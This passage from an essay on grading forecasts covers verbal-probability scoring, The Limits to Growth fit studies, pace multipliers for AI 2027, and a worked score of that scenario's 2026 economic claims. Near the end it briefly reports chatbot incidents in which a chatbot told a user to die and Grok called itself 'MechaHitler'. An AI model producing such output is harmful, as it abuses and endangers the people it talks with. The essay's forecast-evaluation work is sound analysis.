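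1. Extract every unconditional forecast in wording close to the original, however vague.
2. Ask several readers what probability the document implies, whatever they believe themselves, and average their answers.
3. Have other people judge whether each event happened, without showing them the document or the probabilities.
4. Score the average probabilities as if the author had stated them.

The documents contained 237 forecast events, and the judges reached a verdict on 187. When two judges both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time. The inferred probabilities were quite well calibrated, typically differing from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points. But they averaged 74% for events that happened and still averaged 52% for events that didn't.

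Lehner and colleagues attribute this poor separation to authors skipping the obvious and preferring to mention things they expect to happen. As a result, 61% of the inferred probabilities fell between 0.7 and 0.9. AI scenarios probably have the same bias, since few authors list the jobs that AI won't affect.

Most of the readers' work took place years after the events, so hindsight could have influenced it. To check for this, Lehner and colleagues had readers interpret three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 early in that year. Calibration was about as good as for the older Stratfor documents, which suggests that hindsight had little effect. Lehner and colleagues also estimated from the 79% agreement that each judge was right about 88% of the time, and correcting for such errors hardly changed the results.

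The method lets a grader score documents that otherwise couldn't be scored, and it shows how clearly they were written. But the probabilities come from readers. If an author wrote "likely" and meant 60%, and readers understood 80%, the score measures the author's choice of words as well as the forecast. It also can't encourage honesty as a proper score should, because the author never chose a number.

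Averaging readers' interpretations of a phrase before scoring it also makes the author's forecast look more accurate. Suppose half the readers take a phrase to mean 30%, the other half take it to mean 80%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.265, but the averaged forecast of 55% has a squared error of only 0.20. A grader should therefore also report the scores for the lowest and highest interpretations.

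These problems complicate comparisons between text and numbers. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared probabilities inferred from intelligence reports with prices on a prediction market, where participants bet on the same events. On average, the market was 0.114 closer to what happened. A commentary called *Too soon to tell* disputes that this shows the market was more accurate and notes that analysts work under much greater pressure to justify their judgements. Some of the gap may also come from inferring probabilities from the reports' text, since the market's participants gave numbers themselves.

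Words such as "could" and "might" are even harder to score. Mandel and Barnes left them out of their main results. When they counted each as 50%, the Brier score rose to 0.097. A 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so an author who hedged every forecast this way would score 0.25 without having predicted anything.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Brier's formula assumes that the outcomes can't overlap and that one of them must happen. Scenario sets often break both conditions, and forecasters' probabilities may add up to more than 100%, as those of Tetlock's forecasters did after his scenario exercise. Totals above 100% matter most for the logarithmic score, because someone who gave every scenario 100% would get a perfect score.

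If the probabilities add up to more than 100%, the grader can scale them down to 100%. A total below 100% may be deliberate. An author who gives three scenarios 30%, 40% and 20% may be reserving 10% for something else, and scaling up would spread that 10% across the three scenarios. It is better to add "none of these" as a fourth outcome. The ranked probability score can use this outcome only if it has a place in the order, such as "even slower than slow". Otherwise, the grader should use one of the other two rules.

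### Outcomes between scenarios and undecided graders

AI progress in 2030 may fall between moderate and rapid, or graders may not know which scenario fits best. They don't always need to decide. These are the ranked probability scores of forecasts A and B for each possible verdict:

| Verdict | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Moderate | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Rapid | 0.37 | 0.61 |

A beats B by the same margin whether progress was moderate or rapid. B would score better only if the graders thought there was more than a 30% chance that progress had been slow.

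If each forecaster needs a single score, the grader can average the scores under each verdict, weighted by the panel's vote shares. Suppose 60% of a panel votes for moderate and 40% for rapid. A scores 0.6 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.37 = 0.25, and B scores 0.49. Forecasters should know about this rule beforehand, since it rewards them for predicting how the panel will split.

The grader shouldn't treat an unclear outcome as half true. Mandel and Barnes did this in a check on their results, coding unknown outcomes as 0.5 and partial ones as 0.25 or 0.75. A 50% forecast of an unresolvable event then has zero error, whereas averaging its errors under "yes" and "no" gives the usual 0.25. Both methods rank competing forecasts of the same event identically, but coding unknown outcomes as 0.5 makes a record full of vague claims look more accurate than it is.

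If outcomes can't be judged for years, evaluators can compare forecasters with each other. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes scores that measure how far each forecast lies from the average of everyone's forecasts. These scores can help identify promising forecasters early, but they penalise those who are right when the crowd is wrong, the forecasters whom readers of AI scenarios would most like to find.

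### Forecasts that apply only in one scenario

A grader can score the Chicago Fed survey's conditional forecasts only for the scenario that occurred. This scoring is still proper, because forecasters know the condition in advance and an honest forecast gives them the best expected score if the condition comes true. Neither Mandel and Barnes nor Lehner and colleagues scored conditional forecasts, so their results don't show how well experts make them.

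With the logarithmic score, the scores for the two parts add up to the score for the combined forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 14% chance and says that growth would then have a 60% chance of exceeding 3%. If both happen, the scores are 1.97 and 0.51. Their sum, 2.48, is the score for giving the combination a probability of 0.14 × 0.6 = 8.4%. Being right about the consequences of AI progress therefore doesn't remove the penalty for a bad forecast of the progress itself.

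The condition must not depend on the outcome being forecast. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme events can discredit skilful forecasters. For example, a grader who examines only recessions will give high marks to someone who predicts a recession every year. This is another reason for a panel to judge AI progress before it sees the growth figures.

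Timing can cause a similar bias. Rapid progress by 2030 might be obvious in 2028, but nobody can confirm slow progress until the deadline. A ranking published in 2028 using only the questions already settled would favour people who had expected fast change. When a question resolves early, Metaculus still averages scores over the whole planned period and counts the remaining time as zero. A grader of AI scenarios can instead score them all at the deadline.

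## Comparing the path of events with the path in a scenario

A grader who scores probabilities usually has to wait for a deadline. If a scenario describes how things change from year to year, the grader can start much earlier, by checking how closely events have followed the path so far or how fast they are moving along it. Researchers have measured closeness for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the future of the world economy. *AI 2027* has been graded on speed by its own authors.

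### *The Limits to Growth* and thirty years of data

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. The team's computer model, World3, links population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", where the world carries on as before, the economy grows into the early 21st century and collapses around mid-century. The economy is still growing in 2000 in every scenario, although critics have often claimed that the book predicted a collapse by then.

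Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, tested three of the scenarios on data for 1970–2000. (The team had fitted the model to earlier data, so a match before 1970 would prove little.) Besides the standard run, he used "comprehensive technology", in which recycling, pollution control and higher farm yields delay the collapse, and "stabilized world", in which people also choose smaller families and fewer material goods, and avoid it. He measured the fit in three ways:

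- the level, meaning how far the scenario's value in 2000 was from the observed value, as a percentage of the observed value
- the rate of change, meaning the same comparison for how fast the quantity was rising or falling
- the typical gap over the whole period, taken every five years and divided by the average observed value

Turner put differences of up to 20% in level and 50% in rate of change down to uncertainty in the data and the model. These are his results for 2000, where a positive number means that the scenario was too high or changed too fast:

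| | Standard run, level | Standard run, rate of change | Comprehensive technology, level | Stabilized world, level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 25% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | 15% | −15% | 5% | −30% |
| Death rate | 40% | 70% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per person | −5% | −30% | 100% | 25% |
| Industrial output per person | 5% | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Services per person | −5% to 30% | 25% to 470% | 35% to 80% | 45% to 90% |
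| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 80% to 415% | 0% to 30% | −10% to 20% |
| Pollution | 15% | 80% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run matches the observed levels best overall. Turner concluded that it was well within the uncertainty bounds for nearly all the data, in both size and trend, but his figures don't support this for the trends. The trends for the death rate, resources and pollution all fall outside the 50% bound, and so does the trend for services on some measures. Resources and pollution matter most because they later cause the collapse in the standard run. In reality, resources were running down and pollution was building up more slowly than in that run.

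Turner also argued that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would spread to the others and spoil the fit, so a good fit is some evidence for the whole model. But he found that the model's population matched the data only because its birth and death rates were both too high and the errors cancelled out.

The comparison also lacks a baseline. Turner could reject the comprehensive technology scenario because it had twice as much food per person as the real world, but extrapolating the trends up to 1970 would also have shown population, food and industry growing. Without comparing World3 with such an extrapolation, nobody can tell whether the model had any skill. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the data to about forty years and again found that they aligned well with the standard run.

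### Scenarios that have not yet diverged

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, got a different answer with newer data and the 2004 version of World3. She added human welfare and ecological footprint, for a total of ten variables. She also added a fourth scenario with twice the natural resources of the standard run, in which pollution rather than a shortage of resources causes the collapse.

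For each variable, Herrington identified which scenario within Turner's bounds was closest to the observed data, and credited every scenario in a tie. Comprehensive technology was closest or joint closest on seven variables, doubled resources on six, the standard run on four and stabilized world on three. On two variables, no scenario stayed within the bounds.

Comprehensive technology and doubled resources therefore fitted best, but doubled resources ends in collapse, while comprehensive technology, in the 2004 version, ends in only a moderate decline. Their paths hardly differ before 2020, so the data couldn't show which was more accurate. Both put population 5% too low, for example. All four scenarios were within 4% of the observed level of human welfare, and comprehensive technology fitted that variable best only because its rate of change was 40% off, inside the 50% bound, while two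 of the others were 62% and 67% off. Herrington warns that another year of data could change which scenario fits best.

The choice of data can matter more than the choice of scenario. Herrington measured pollution by carbon dioxide and by discarded plastic, and the standard run was 20% too low on one measure and 64% too high on the other. The rate of change is also an unreliable measure when a quantity barely moves, because the grader divides by a number close to zero. For the ecological footprint, the scenarios missed the rate of change by 247% to 940%, although none missed the level by more than 19%.

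Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, compared eight variables over the past fifty years and reversed part of Herrington's ranking. They found the standard run slightly closer to actual events than doubled resources, with total errors of 0.33 and 0.35. Leaving out industrial output is enough to reverse this order, both with their weights and with equal ones.

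They also let an algorithm adjust up to 35 of the model's parameters to fit the data. This cut the total error to 0.27, and the model still collapsed between 2024 and 2030. But some of the new parameters are hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect grew from 20 years to more than 110, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%. With different weights and starting values, the algorithm chose different parameters. A model with this many adjustable parts can reproduce fifty years of fairly smooth growth in many ways. Nebel and colleagues also say that the model's relationships are valid only for the "rising edge", before the peak.

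For the same reason, so much data has not settled the oldest dispute about the book. As Herrington recounts, economists such as Robert Solow objected that World3 has no prices. In a real economy, a scarce resource becomes expensive and people look for substitutes. Data from decades in which resources were still plentiful can't show whether higher prices and substitution would prevent a collapse.

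A grader can estimate in advance how long two scenarios will take to separate. If one path grows at a rate of *g*₁ a year and the other at *g*₂, the gap between them exceeds a tolerance *b* after about

ln(1 + *b*) / (*g*₁ − *g*₂) years.

With the Chicago Fed survey's growth forecasts (2.5% a year overall, 3.3% under rapid AI progress) and Turner's tolerance of 20%, it would take about 23 years to tell the two paths apart. A tolerance of 2%, which is more reasonable for a rich country's output, would cut this to two and a half years, though a recession could easily hide a gap that small. This calculation is worth making for every indicator before grading, so that those that cannot separate the scenarios in time can be dropped.

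### The pace of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent (far better than people at practically every mental task) by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened.

The method has four steps. The forecasters write a detailed path, wait, and check whether events are roughly on it or heading somewhere else. If events are on the path, they estimate how fast the world is moving along it and stretch or shorten the rest of the forecast to match. The estimate is a pace multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

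For a single measure, the idea amounts to

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value / time the world took to reach it.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published and $500 billion by October 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June. Counted in whole months, the rise took two months in the scenario and six in reality, so the actual pace was about 0.33 times the scenario's. The AI Futures Project estimated 0.44. Over such a short period, moving one of the dates by a couple of weeks is enough to explain the difference.

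OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation was well below the scenario's. Computing power grew mostly at the scenario's pace, although estimates of the largest training run were very uncertain.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, the scenario had AI improving from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The predicted score was 14% too high, which is within Turner's bound of 20%. But AI had gained 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the predicted improvement. When the starting value is close to the predicted one, a pace multiplier makes a scenario look much less accurate than a comparison of levels does.

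Across all the quantitative measures, the assessment puts the pace of progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's. At that pace, it estimates that the takeoff, the period from fully automated programming to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of over 2027. The range can be reproduced by counting from the beginning of April 2025. The start of 2027 is 21 months after that date, and 21 / 0.65 is about 32 months, which leads to December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after it, and 33 / 0.65 is about 51 months, which leads to June 2029.

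The start of that range is slightly too early. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, and counting from then gives March 2028. The authors also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moves their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### How the average changes the answer

The 65% is an average, and its value depends on how the 15 quantitative predictions are combined. Averaging them by category gives a pace of 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Across the individual predictions, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%.

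The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to produce a mean of 75%. The authors prefer the average by category because they don't consider computing power that central to AI progress. What mainly makes them uncertain is how capable a given amount of computing power will make an AI system. This is a good reason, and it also led them to the result that flatters their scenario less. But the dates depend heavily on the choice:

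| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The grader also needs to decide which path counts as the scenario. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a programming task AI can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, this length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the scenario's own model. But the graph originally published with the scenario mistakenly showed a steeper path, and the length was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that one. Readers relying on the published graph would have expected the steeper path, so a strict grader should report the 0.66 as well.

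### Later and independent gradings

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as its main estimate. At that pace, the project expected AI to take over programming around the middle of 2027.

Part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in the list of measures. The project dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had been one of the slowest measures. It also dropped its predictions about computing power for late 2025, which could have had the opposite effect. Showing how much AI progress really sped up would require publishing the pace for the measures that appear in both gradings. Some measures did catch up. The valuation of the leading AI companies went from less than half the predicted pace to about on schedule within a few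 months, so a multiplier calculated on a single date can quickly become outdated.

The biggest numerical miss in August was public attention to AI. A survey showed no increase, but the authors felt that people were paying much more attention than a year earlier and wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right about the public, but replacing an indicator only after it has failed would make the scenario look more accurate than it was. They considered the story's section on early 2026, about the automation of programming, very accurate. They considered the section on mid-2026 more of a miss because, as far as they could tell, China had not brought its AI companies together in one national project.

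Other people have graded *AI 2027* without using a multiplier. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) estimated that events were about one month behind the scenario, because every prediction for August 2025 had "essentially" come true by the end of September. "Essentially" is a loose standard here, since the SWE-bench score was still short of the prediction at the end of the year, at 81%.

A delay and a pace lead to different forecasts even when they describe the same data. If the events of the scenario's first five months took six months, the pace is 83%. A constant delay of one month would put superintelligence in January 2028, but a constant pace of 83% would put it in July 2028. A delay makes sense if something held events up once, and a pace makes sense if everything takes longer than in the scenario. A few months of data can't show which is true.

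An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from the scenario. About a year after publication, its verdicts were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Leaving out those that nobody could test yet raises this to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones too raises it to 87%. The tracker's figures roughly agree with those of the AI Futures Project, but this is weak confirmation because the tracker uses the project's grading as one of its reference points.

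The tracker is more useful for showing differences in timing that a single multiplier hides. Most of the predicted AI abilities were arriving late, while several of the predicted developments in security and government came early. The clearest early case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities on its own. The scenario had placed this in early 2027, about a year after it actually happened. If the dangers arrive early and the abilities that were supposed to cause them arrive late, adjusting the scenario's speed can't correct the order of events.

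### Two years of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A scorecard from mid-2026 gives verdicts on eight of its claims and does not estimate a pace:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
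| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment in AI accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his projections |
| Open-source AI fades, leaving American companies with a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts a formal AI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| AI begins to improve itself explosively in 2027–29 | Too early |
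| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Three good verdicts out of four don't amount to a hit rate of 75%, because "on track" does not mean "true". The claims with the largest potential effects also have no verdict. This will be the case for most scenarios that end dramatically, because their early chapters describe existing trends continuing.

The verdict on open-source AI depends on how one reads the claim. The best open models were three to six months behind the leading ones, so they were hardly fading. But the leading models did remain proprietary, and one reader argued that the claim was a miss, though not a clear one. The grader chose the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's advice to guard AI companies' secrets depends on it. The grader also stated in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row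 would reopen the verdict. More graders should do this, since it keeps them from defending an old verdict after the evidence has changed.

In an earlier evaluation, Nathan Delisle audited the essay's figures after one year and found the predicted growth roughly supported, but individual models lay up to a factor of three above or below the trend. That is a year's predicted improvement in algorithms, so a grader who looked at only one new model could easily misjudge the pace. In another evaluation, from March 2026, Jamie Harris noted that AI had reached the predicted benchmark scores without the shocking leap Aschenbrenner had described, which a grader who tracked only the numbers would miss.

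### What a pace multiplier assumes

A multiplier makes sense only if events are heading in the direction the scenario predicts. The AI Futures Project's method includes a check for this but no rule for what to do if the check fails. Some errors can't be expressed as a difference in pace. In *AI 2027*, for example, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the scenario's authors found that the real lead was at most about two months. A closer race is a different scenario rather than a slower one, and it might lead companies to take more risks.

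Stretching the dates also assumes that events in the later chapters will be delayed by the same factor as those in the early ones. *AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary growth until early 2027, followed by a sudden leap once AI speeds up its own development. Data from 2025 test the ordinary growth but provide very little evidence about the leap, just as data on a growing economy could not test the collapse in World3. The AI Futures Project expected it to be hard, even by the end of 2026, to know with confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

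Revising a starting value can also distort the measured pace. The AI Futures Project estimates how much AI speeds up AI research, which it calls uplift. After publishing its scenario, it learned of a METR trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. By late 2025, it thought uplift had reached roughly the level it had originally assumed for the start. Measured from the original starting value, uplift grew at only 17% of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project says this grade is arguably unfairly harsh, because there was significant progress during the year.

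For example, suppose a scenario has uplift growing from 1.2 to 1.4, but the true values turn out to be 1.0 and 1.2. Uplift hasn't grown at all if measured from the scenario's starting value, but it has grown by 0.2, as predicted, if measured from the true one. Turner avoids this confusion by reporting the level and the rate of change separately. In this case, the level would show that uplift is lower than predicted, and the rate would show that the gap isn't widening.

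A multiplier also doesn't measure skill. Suppose a quantity stands at 100, and the existing trend would take it to 150 in a year while a scenario takes it to 200. If it reaches 165, its pace is 65% of the scenario's, but the trend was closer, missing by 15 while the scenario missed by 35. A survey of forecasters about AI in 2025 provides a comparison for *AI 2027*. Like the scenario, the forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench, predicting 88% for the end of the year when the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, whereas the scenario came within about 10% of OpenAI's. This is some evidence of skill on revenue, which can't be inferred from a pace of 65%.

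The authors graded their own qualitative claims most generously, finding most of them on pace and using phrases such as "seems fairly accurate" and "broadly accurate". They had written that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. They didn't think this had become especially common, but judged the prediction correct in spirit because people were giving agents more independence. They had also written that companies would update their models "frequently", and counted the faster pace of releases as support. One reader had expected daily or weekly retraining and gave the prediction a B or B minus.

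The authors acknowledge that other sentences were already true when the scenario came out, and these would fail Armstrong's profit test. At least one sentence may be false. In the scenario, by late 2025 there are no longer any incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this only as a potential counterexample, because their prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and users had partly provoked Grok. The exclusion was in a footnote from the start, so it is a legitimate defence. The word "frequently" had no such footnote. To score it strictly, a grader would have had to ask the authors in April 2025 how many updates a year they meant.

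## A worked score for one AI-economy scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) has a short chapter about late 2026, "AI Takes Some Jobs", with enough claims about the economy to try out the whole method. Most of the data needed to score them was available by early December 2026. The published gradings of the scenario are mainly about its pace, and they combine its claims about the economy with those about AI's abilities and computing power.

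It is fair to grade the chapter as a forecast. The authors call the scenario their "best guess", say their goal is "predictive accuracy", and consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. They also call it one of many possible futures, so they may not have thought every detail was more likely than not.

### The claims and the rules

The economic claims for 2026 are:

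1. AI has started to take jobs.
2. AI has also created new jobs.
3. The job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil".
4. AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches.
5. People who know how to manage teams of AIs are "making a killing".
6. The stock market has gone up 30% in 2026.
7. OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that have best integrated AI assistants led the rise.
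8. The leading AI company has $55 billion in annualised revenue.
9. The same company is worth $2.5 trillion.

OpenBrain is the scenario's fictional leading AI company. The AI Futures Project gave the figures in the last two claims when it listed what it would track in 2026. The list omits a protest in Washington, which isn't an economic outcome, and the scenario's figures for computing costs and electricity, which outsiders can't easily check.

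Nobody set grading rules for these claims in April 2025, so a grader now has to choose the rules already knowing most of the outcomes. Simple rules leave less room for bias. A claim that passes strict grading gets one point. With directional credit, a claim that fails strict grading gets half a point if the quantity moved at least half as far as predicted, or if the main part of a qualitative claim came true. A claim that passes strict grading loses half a point if the quantity moved more than twice as far as predicted.

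The baseline is a forecaster who, in April 2025, expected existing trends to continue. This forecaster gets one point if the forecast and the outcome fall on the same side of the scenario's threshold, and half a point if the forecast misses but meets the directional rule.

### The stock market

The claim about a 30% rise gives a year but doesn't name an index. The S&P 500 is a sensible choice because it covers most of the value of American shares. It closed at 7,297.07 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). It had ended 2025 at about 6,845, so the gain was 6.6%. By then, the Dow Jones was up about 6% and the Nasdaq Composite about 4%.

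The S&P 500 would have to gain another 22% before the end of December to be up 30%. The verdict is provisional only because the year isn't over. Measuring the index on a better day wouldn't change it. Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026) reports that the index fell to just over 10% below its October record in the week before Thanksgiving, which implies that the record was only about 12% or 13% above the end of 2025.

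The claim is a strict miss, and it gets no directional credit because the market rose less than a quarter as far as predicted. A rule that rewarded any rise would have given it half a point, but the index rises in most years. It has gained 30% or more in only four calendar years since 1957, when it took its present form. A trend forecaster would have expected a gain of around 8%, the long-run average without dividends, or at most about 24%, the pace of 2023 and 2024. Both are below 30%, so this baseline gets the point.

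The scenario may have missed for reasons other than a misjudgement of AI. The war with Iran pushed up fuel prices, inflation was high, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December, none of which was in the scenario. But doubts about AI also held the market back. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes investors' worry that AI won't produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centres.

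Claim 7, about which companies led the rise, is harder to grade. The Associated Press called technology companies, especially those focused on AI, the driving force behind the market's gains in 2026. But Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), down from about $4.5 trillion at the end of 2025. No leading AI developer could have led the market for most of the year, because none had listed its shares. Strictly, the claim is a miss, but it gets half a point because AI companies did lead as a group. Nvidia and other AI companies had also led in 2023 and 2024, so a trend forecaster would have made nearly the same claim and earned the same half point.

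### The leading company's revenue

Claim 8 has a threshold and a deadline, but the grader has to decide which company is the leader. Revenue is the most convenient test. Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), citing the company's filing with the financial regulator. OpenAI had about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Anthropic is therefore the leader by revenue, and the claim is a hit. It would be a near miss if the grader chose OpenAI.

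The two companies count revenue differently. Sacra, which researches private companies, says Anthropic records everything customers pay through cloud partners such as Amazon and treats the partners' share as an expense. OpenAI leaves out the partners' share of some sales. But subtracting the partners' share would bring Anthropic's revenue below $55 billion only if that share were almost a third of the total, so this still looks like a hit.

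Revenue also grew faster than predicted. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion at the end of July. Anthropic therefore passed the threshold about half a year early. OpenAI was the leader at the start of 2025, with annualised revenue of roughly $5.5 billion. From that starting point, the leading company's revenue rose about one and a half times as much as the scenario predicted, which is within the limit for full directional credit.

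The baseline is close to the scenario. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Two more years at that rate would have taken OpenAI from $5.5 billion to about $53 billion. A forecaster following that trend would have predicted slightly less than $55 billion, which is wrong but gets half a point.

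Epoch AI has also fitted a trend to each company's revenue and found that OpenAI's grew 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the trend forecast would have been $64 billion, and the baseline would have earned the full point. But the fit includes data from after April 2025, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have had.

The scenario's website also gives revenue for the whole calendar year. A copy from July 2026 shows $35 billion, but a market that opened on the forecasting site Manifold in 2025, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025), quotes the figure as $45 billion. Anthropic will probably pass both. It took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and six months at July's rate would add about $32 billion. OpenAI's total is probably between $35 billion and $40 billion, so its verdict could depend on which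 figure is used. This is a good reason to save a copy of a scenario on the day it appears.

### The leading company's value

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, so the leading company's value no longer depends on private funding rounds, but it is still unclear. ABC News puts it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reports $1.3 trillion at the same share price of about $97. The two valuations imply 18.0 billion and 13.4 billion shares. The higher count probably includes shares that the company has promised to employees and investors but not yet issued.

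On 27 November the shares closed at $91.88, which values the company at $1.65 trillion with the higher share count and $1.23 trillion with the lower. Both are strict misses. Even with the higher count, the first day's high of $115 a share gives only about $2.1 trillion, and the price would have to rise by half from the 27 November close to reach $2.5 trillion by the end of the year.

The number of shares does affect the directional grade. OpenAI, then the most valuable AI developer, was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared, so the scenario predicted a rise of $2.2 trillion. The leading company's value has risen by 62% of that amount using the higher share count, which earns half a point, and by 42% using the lower count, which earns nothing. The score below uses the higher count because investors usually care about all the shares that will have a claim on the profits.

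If the leader's value grew as fast as revenue did in 2024, it would reach about $2.2 trillion by the end of 2026. A trend forecaster using that growth rate would have correctly said "less than $2.5 trillion". But OpenAI's valuation had almost doubled in the six months before April 2025, and extending that trend gives about $2.9 trillion. Revenue growth is the more cautious choice, since valuations of private companies change only when someone invests, but the baseline would lose its point if it used the valuation trend instead.

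### Junior software engineers

"Turmoil" suggests a rough direction but no quantity. The first reading to try is that beginners are finding it much harder to get work. The best indicator is probably the employment gap for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put it at 19% in August 2026. The claim doesn't specify a cause, so we can score it without knowing whether AI produced the gap.

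The indicator isn't ideal, because it covers many occupations besides software. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* quotes Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, as calling exposure to AI "too blunt a measure" to predict which jobs will be disrupted soon. His criticism is about forecasting, but it also applies to a grader who uses exposed occupations as a stand-in for software. However, Morningstar saw signs of an increasingly tough job market for graduates in April 2026.

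On this reading, the claim is a provisional hit, though data for the last months of 2026 could still reverse it. The baseline also gets a point, because the decline had begun well before the scenario appeared. In the study's first version, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its late-2022 peak by July 2025.

### The score

Claims 1, 2, 4 and 5 have no verdict. These are the results for the other five, all provisional until the year's final data are out:

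| Claim for 2026 | Form | Latest figure | Strict | Directional | Trend forecast | Trend, strict | Trend, directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turmoil for junior software engineers | Words | 19% employment gap (August) | 1 | 1 | Employment keeps falling | 1 | 1 |
| Stock market up 30% | Number | Up 6.6% (4 December) | 0 | 0 | Up by less than 30% | 1 | 1 |
| OpenBrain, Nvidia and AI adopters lead | Words | AI companies led, Nvidia fell (November) | 0 | ½ | Nvidia and other AI companies lead | 0 | ½ |
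| Revenue of $55 billion | Number | $81 billion (31 October) | 1 | 1 | About $53 billion | 0 | ½ |
| Value of $2.5 trillion | Number | $1.65 trillion (27 November) | 0 | ½ | About $2.2 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **2 of 5 (40%)** | **3 of 5 (60%)** | | **3 of 5 (60%)** | **4 of 5 (80%)** |

Counting all nine claims, the strict hit rate is 22%.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the scenario because it set bold thresholds and forecast "yes" on all of them, whereas the trend forecaster could answer "no". Comparing the size of the errors avoids this problem but gives a similar result. The trend was closer on the stock market and the valuation, and the scenario was closer on revenue, by about $2 billion out of $81 billion.

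Five claims are far too few to test skill. Tossing a coin for each would get at least two right 81% of the time, and the scenario's score differs from the baseline's by only one claim. The claims also overlap, because the stock market's rise, its leaders and the value of the top AI company all depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI. One bad month for AI shares, such as November 2026, could make all three wrong.

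### Changing two judgement calls

A grader might object to leaving out the chapter's main claim, that AI has started to take jobs. One way to include it is to ignore the cause and ask whether employers are cutting jobs. The answer then depends on the series:

- Total payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the claim is a hit.
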